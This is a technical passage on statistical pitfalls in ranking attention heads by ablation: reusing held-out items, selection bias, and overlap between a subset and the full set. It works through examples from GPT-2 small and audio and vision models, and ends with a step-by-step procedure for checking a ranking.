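### Using held-out items again and again

Held-out items give an unbiased result the first time a researcher uses them. But if the researcher dislikes the result, changes the selection and tests it on the same items, those items begin to influence which components get chosen. After enough rounds, they serve the same role as discovery items.

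Suppose a researcher has 20 candidate circuits, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 100 held-out items. Each result has a standard error of 4 points. If the circuits' errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% or 88%. The researcher could then report a 7-point gain on held-out items, even though all 20 circuits have the same true accuracy.

The safest approach is to hold out a set of items until the selection is finished, then use it only once. When items come from templates, a researcher can often generate a new set for each test.

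For a fixed benchmark, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers an algorithm called Thresholdout that allows some reuse of held-out items. When a researcher queries the average effect of a particular head, for example, Thresholdout calculates it on both the discovery and the held-out items. If the two answers are close, it returns the discovery answer, which reveals very little about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning answers when the budget runs out.

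The protection is limited. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this kind of method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out items. The researcher also has to send every question through the algorithm, because looking even once at the raw held-out scores of all 144 heads would remove the protection.

### When selection on a subset is harmless

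Selecting components on a subset of items does not bias their reported effects if the researcher uses the subset only to choose which components to measure and then measures them on new items. Some of the selected components may turn out to be unimportant.

Reusing the selection items in the final measurement matters little if the final set is much larger. Suppose a researcher picks the best of the 144 useless heads on 100 items, then measures it on a full test set of 5,000 items that includes those 100. The false drop of 6.5 points on the 100 items adds 6.5 × 100/5,000, or 0.13 points, to the measured drop. With a full set of 200 items, it would add 3.25 points.

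Selection also causes almost no bias when a component is so far ahead that it would rank first on nearly any sample. In the invented model with six heads, head A has an effect of 2.00 and the next head has an effect of 0.52. The standard error of the difference between them is 0.06, so noise has practically no influence on which head comes first, and A's score needs no correction for selection. B and C are nearly tied, so whichever came second would still have an inflated score.

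Finally, a researcher can reuse the same items if the noise in the reported result is independent of the noise that affected the selection. This independence can be hard to ensure. Suppose someone selects heads by their average effect on two tasks and then tests whether they matter more for one task than for the other. If the scores are equally noisy on both tasks, selection inflates both effects equally and the difference between them stays unbiased. But if one task has 300 items and the other has 100, with the same noise per item, selection inflates the effect on the smaller task three times as much, so the heads will appear to matter more for that task.

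## How to check a subset ranking against the full test set

Correlating components' scores on a subset with their scores on the full test set overstates the agreement between the two, because the full set contains the subset.

### Correlating a subset with a set that contains it

Suppose no head has a real effect, so that every score is pure noise with a standard deviation of σ per item. A researcher scores the heads on n items and then on all N items. The full-set score is a weighted average of the subset score and the score on the remaining items:

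full = (n/N) · subset + (1 − n/N) · rest

The subset and the rest are independent, so the covariance between the subset score and the full-set score is n/N times the subset's variance of σ²/n, or σ²/N. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = (σ²/N) / √(σ²/n · σ²/N) = √(n/N)

With 250 items out of 1,000, the subset's correlation with the full set is 0.5 even though the ranking contains no information. For 144 heads, that is six standard errors above zero, so an ordinary significance test would strongly reject zero correlation. The subset and the full set would share nearly three of their top ten heads on average, compared with 0.7 for two separate samples.

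The overlap also inflates agreement when heads really differ. This table assumes that scores based on 100 items have a reliability of 0.6:

| Items in subset | Against all 1,000, no real differences | Against all 1,000, real differences | Against 500 separate items, real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
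| 500 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Comparing the subset with the remaining items, or with a fixed number of separate items as in the last column, avoids this problem. If no head matters, the correlation averages zero. If heads differ, it equals √(r(n) · r(M)), where r(n) is the reliability of the subset scores and r(M) is the reliability of scores on the M separate items. Dividing by √r(M) corrects for noise in the separate items and gives an estimate of the correlation between the subset scores and the true effects. For the subset of 100, this is 0.73/0.94, or about 0.77.

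The 0.80 correlation correctly describes how closely the subset reproduces the full-set scores, so a researcher who cares only about those 1,000 items can still use it. The correlation isn't evidence that the ranking would hold on other items.

Psychologists who shorten intelligence tests have the same problem. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* corrects for the measurement error that a short form shares with the full scale it was taken from.

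Curves of agreement against subset size can be misleading for the same reason. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) ranks learning algorithms on 57 control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on 25% of subsets of 10 datasets, 15% of subsets of 20, and about 10% of subsets of 25. Part of this decline is automatic, because disagreement must reach zero when the subset includes all 57 datasets.

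The inflation is smaller when the subset is a small share of the full set. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well small subsets rank whole language models. They drew each subset from one half of a benchmark, calculated most of their results on that same half, and used the other half as a separate check. With a subset of 250 from about 6,000 questions, noise alone would give a correlation of only 0.2.

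### A ranking that repeated almost exactly

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) generated 200 items and split them into 100 for discovery and 100 held out before scoring any heads. Each item gave GPT-2 small four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang scored each of the 144 heads by the average fall in the fourth word's log-probability when the head's output was set to zero.

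The scores on the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974. About 24 items would have been enough to reach 0.9, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. However, all the items follow one template, so the result is weak evidence about other wordings. Huang also tested only one split.

Huang then took the five heads with the highest discovery scores and compared their average effect on the held-out items with that of random heads:

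| Heads | Average held-out effect, in nats | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Top five from discovery | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The first range is a 95% confidence interval, and the other two cover the middle 90% of 1,000 random draws. A loss of 0.412 nats (natural-log units) reduces the right word's probability by about a third. None of the random draws had an average effect as large as the top five's, which gives a p-value of 0.001 for each comparison.

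These p-values add little to the rank correlation. There are 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144, so if the ranking repeats almost exactly, a random five will almost never match the top five. The effect sizes are more informative. The selected heads had 14 times the average effect of random heads and eight times that of heads from the same layers. Huang averaged the effects of single heads and did not ablate all five together, so their joint effect could be larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

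### A hook in the wrong place

Researchers usually ablate heads with a hook, which is code that changes numbers inside the model as it runs. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per token. The attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes the heads' outputs. To ablate one head, the hook has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the projection. Huang found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after the projection, when the heads' outputs were already mixed.

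Suppose a block has two heads, which output 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. The correct way to ablate the first head is to zero its output before the projection, which gives 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the projection instead gives 0 and 2, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

When Huang ranked the heads both ways, the scores had a correlation of only 0.057 and the two top-five lists shared no heads. The same thing happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. The misplaced hook causes the same error on every item, so its ranking could be as repeatable as the correct one, and adding items would not reveal the error.

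A few tests can catch coding errors. Huang checked that the hook zeroed only the chosen head's part of the projection's input, and that removing the hook restored the original output. Basavaraj and Kumar rebuilt the heads' outputs from the recorded attention weights and values, then compared them with the projection's actual input. They rejected any relative error above 1%. On Pythia-160M, correct code had an error of 0.02%, while mistakes such as reversing the order of the heads produced errors of about 140% to 150%.

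### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of Huang's copying items correctly. Huang also used 200 addition problems to test whether the heads mattered only for copying, and the model got none of them right.

If the model's accuracy is already 0%, ablating a head can't lower it, so every head whose ablation doesn't raise accuracy scores zero. If all 144 heads tie and the software breaks ties by head number, the rankings from two halves of the items will match perfectly but give no information about which heads matter.

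When accuracy is near its ceiling, it can detect severe damage but misses smaller changes. In the copying task, the correct word had a typical probability of 0.44. A drop of 0.412 nats in log-probability would reduce that to 0.29, which may still be higher than the probability of any other word. Huang therefore ranked the heads by log-probability, which can still change when accuracy is near either extreme.

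### Whether the heads are specific to the task

Huang also compared the heads' effects on copying and addition. Ablating the top five heads lowered log-probability by an average of 0.139 nats more on copying than on addition, compared with a difference of 0.011 nats for random heads. But 7.8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference as the top five (p = 0.078). In a planned repeat with 500 items per task, the top five's difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

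The first result implies that ablating these heads lowered log-probability on addition by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the effect on copying. Much of their importance may therefore not be specific to copying. However, the model cannot do addition, and a change in the probability of an answer it never gives may not reflect damage to arithmetic.

More items might not have made the result significant. They reduce the noise in each head's score, but random sets of heads also differ in how specific they really are, and adding items doesn't reduce that variation. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads' effect was larger on copying than on addition (p = 0.001).

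### How many matched controls to draw

Some highly repeatable rankings select heads that do no better than random ones. Kadir and Sonntag found that their lists of 100 visual heads shared at least 96 members between random halves of the data. To test whether these heads could steer the model's answers, they forced the heads to attend either to the picture containing the right answer or to one containing a wrong answer, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. None of their 12 lists steered significantly better than random heads from the same layers.

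Single random sets gave differences in probability from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who drew only one as a control could have reached very different conclusions depending on the set.

*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) found similar variation in models that take audio input. Das made selected heads attend to one of six speakers and counted how often the model then described that speaker. In Ultravox, one group of 29 heads succeeded 38% of the time, while five random groups of the same size, matched by layer, succeeded between 1% and 65% of the time. In Qwen2-Audio, five random groups of 34 heads all succeeded between 13% and 16% of the time.

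Resampling the items does not measure this variation, because every resample uses the same control heads. Das therefore gives no bootstrap interval for the difference between a selected set and a random control, and reports the results of several draws instead.

With R control sets, of which b have at least as large an effect as the selected set, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With 20 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 250 it is 0.004. Correcting for multiple tests raises the number of controls needed. Kadir and Sonntag corrected for their 12 lists with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so with 20 controls per list none could have passed at the 5% level. They drew 250 controls for two lists in a separate test that blocked heads from attending to the image. Both lists beat every control, and their corrected p-values were 0.048.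 In general, the strongest of m results needs at least 20m − 1 controls to be able to pass.

Controls should contain as many heads from each layer as the selected set does, but none of the selected heads. Matching them on whatever the selection favoured can also help. Kadir and Sonntag matched random heads to the selected ones by how much they attended to the image, and the selected heads' advantage in the blocking test remained.

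Researchers who average single-head effects, as Huang did, can draw controls without running more ablations because those scores already exist. Measuring joint effects requires a separate ablation for every control set.

### Testing retrieval heads on held-out items

A held-out ablation can also test a ranking based on a measure that takes less compute than ablation. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that process text, images and sound, and ranked attention heads by how strongly they attended to the evidence for an answer. In their main test, they hid a six-digit number in a long video, either spoken or shown in a one-second banner, and asked the model for it. They scored each head by its attention to the number when asked this question, minus its attention to the number when asked an uninformative one, and called the top 5% of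 heads retrieval heads.

They then ablated those heads on items they had not used for the ranking. As controls, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, using three random draws. The effect of the selected heads is the additional drop:

E = average accuracy after control ablations − accuracy after ablating the selected heads

Ablating the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reduced accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to 0%, while ablating the controls reduced it only to 96.9%. E, the difference between the two resulting accuracies, was therefore 96.9 points.

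Wang, Li and colleagues also tested 14 heads in this model that ranked in the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers. Ablating these heads caused an additional drop on eight other benchmarks, ranging from 4.0 points on MMMU (university-level questions) to 22.3 points on MathVista (mathematics with pictures). The additional drop was statistically significant on four of the eight.

They tested significance with a paired cluster bootstrap, which allows for related items. The usual method has four steps:

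1. Put related items in the same group, such as all questions about one video.
2. Draw whole groups with replacement until there are as many groups as before.
3. Calculate E on the drawn items, using the same items for the selected heads and the controls.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and see how much E varies.

They also applied Holm's procedure. For eight tasks, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

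Three control draws are few by Das's standard. The small number hardly matters for the drop to 0%, where the selected heads and the controls differ by almost 97 points. But for additional drops of 4 or 5 points, a different three sets of random heads could change the result noticeably, and a bootstrap over items alone would not show this variation.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
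|---|---|
| Does the whole order repeat? | Rank correlation |
| Did the subset find the components that rank highest on the full set? | Recall of the full-set top k |
| Do the selected components matter as much as the best ones? | Share of the best achievable effect |
| Which differences between components are large enough to trust? | Agreement for pairs with a given gap |

Recall is the top-k overlap divided by k. If eight of the ten highest-ranked heads on the full set are also in the subset's top ten, recall is 80%. The recall expected by chance depends on which layers the heads come from. Two random sets of 100 heads from Ultravox's 1,024 would share about 10, but Das calculates that a random set drawn from the same layers as the selected heads would share about 20 with them.

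The share of the best achievable effect is

share = effect of the selected set / effect of the best set of the same size

In the invented model with six heads, Subset 2 has a recall of only 50% but a share of 99%. Das found something similar in a real model, Qwen2-Audio. The top 100 heads steered the model to the right speaker 98% of the time, and random selections of 66 of those heads did so 94% of the time on average.

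Finding the best set of k heads would require testing every combination, so researchers usually have to use the full-set top k instead. Because that set may not be the best one, the share can exceed 100%, as it did for the five heads that Bair and colleagues found with 300 masks. The researcher should measure both sets on items that neither ranking used, since the full-set top k was selected on the full set and its measured effect there is inflated. If random controls also have a substantial effect, subtracting it from the effects of both sets gives a more useful share.

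For the last measure in the table, Yauney and colleagues grouped pairs of models by the gap in their full-benchmark accuracy and calculated how often a subset put each pair in the right order. The measure is the smallest gap at which the subset did so at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no selection method could reliably order models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark. With 25 questions, 51% of comparisons between models with 8 billion parameters did not meet the 80% standard. A single rank correlation for all the models would not show which comparisons were reliable.

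The same calculation works for heads. For the original pair, heads A and B, an 80% standard would require about 105 items, compared with 403 for the 95% standard used earlier.

### A procedure for the full check

Suppose a researcher wants the top ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and has a test set of 5,000 items.

1. Choose the metric, the type of ablation, k, and the smallest gap that matters. Set aside 1,000 items for the final test, keeping items from the same template together. Test the hook on a few other items, and check that performance is not at a floor or ceiling.
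2. Score all the heads on a pilot sample of about 100 of the remaining items. Use it to estimate the noise in the differences between heads and to see how crowded the scores are near the cutoff. A pilot on another model is a poor substitute. Basavaraj and Kumar measured a reliability of 0.67 in Pythia-1.4B with 32 documents per half, but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M with 64.
3. Choose n with the formulas given earlier. For the log-probability values assumed there, separating a top ten takes about 560 items.
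4. Score every head on those items and save its effect on each one. Split the items at random many times, rank the heads on subsets of 35, 70, 140 and 280, and compare each ranking with scores on the other 280 items. Plot agreement against subset size. This takes no new runs because the effects are already saved.
5. If agreement is still rising steeply at 280, add more items. If it has levelled off at a low value, look for near-ties or for templates that disagree. Once it is high enough for the purpose (Méloux and colleagues suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 for circuits), fix the list of heads.
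6. Ablate the ten heads together on the 1,000 held-out items, then do the same with 99 matched control sets.
7. Score the ten heads exactly on all 5,000 items, along with every other head that could plausibly belong in the top ten.

If the last step changes the list, the held-out result applies only to the old list, and the new list needs to be tested on fresh items.

If 25 heads reach the last step, the procedure takes about 290,000 runs, including 100,000 for the held-out test. Scoring all 144 heads on all 5,000 items would take 720,000 runs. This is probably worthwhile if enough compute is available, because it removes any doubt about the order of the heads on those items. The held-out test would still be needed to measure the joint effect of the ten heads.

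### When the full set is too costly

For neurons, or for very long prompts, scoring even the finalists on every item may take too much compute. A random sample of new items can then replace the full set. If the difference between two components has a standard deviation of 0.30 nats across items, the mean difference over 500 new items has a standard error of about 0.013 nats. That is precise enough to confirm a gap of 0.05 nats, but not one of 0.01.

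Attribution patching can cover all the items with little computation, and the researcher can use exact measurements to correct its estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang developed two ways to do this. For a single prompt, they take exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates and of a smaller sample spread across large and small estimates. Then they shift every unmeasured estimate by the median error in that sample. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. But the shift is the same for every unmeasured neuron, so it doesn't change their order relative to one another.

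The second method is more useful for rankings over many prompts. It measures each component's typical error on a few separate prompts and uses that to correct the component's average, which can change the ranking. For attention heads on a factual task, it reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

Researchers can also correct only the estimates that look unreliable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags those estimates and recalculates them with a formula that allows for curvature. Recalculating 7% of components in Pythia-410M reduced the median error by 10%, and recalculating 19% in Gemma-2-2B reduced it by 30%.

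The researcher may have rejected some important components. If they measure 60 random rejected components exactly and none belongs in the top k, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected components do. That could still leave up to six missed heads out of 144, or about 1,800 missed neurons in GPT-2 small. The random-subset test that Kramár and colleagues describe is better suited to neurons, because each run tests many rejected components at once. If neither check is feasible, the researcher can still claim that the selected neurons matter more than matched controls, but not that they are the most important in the model.
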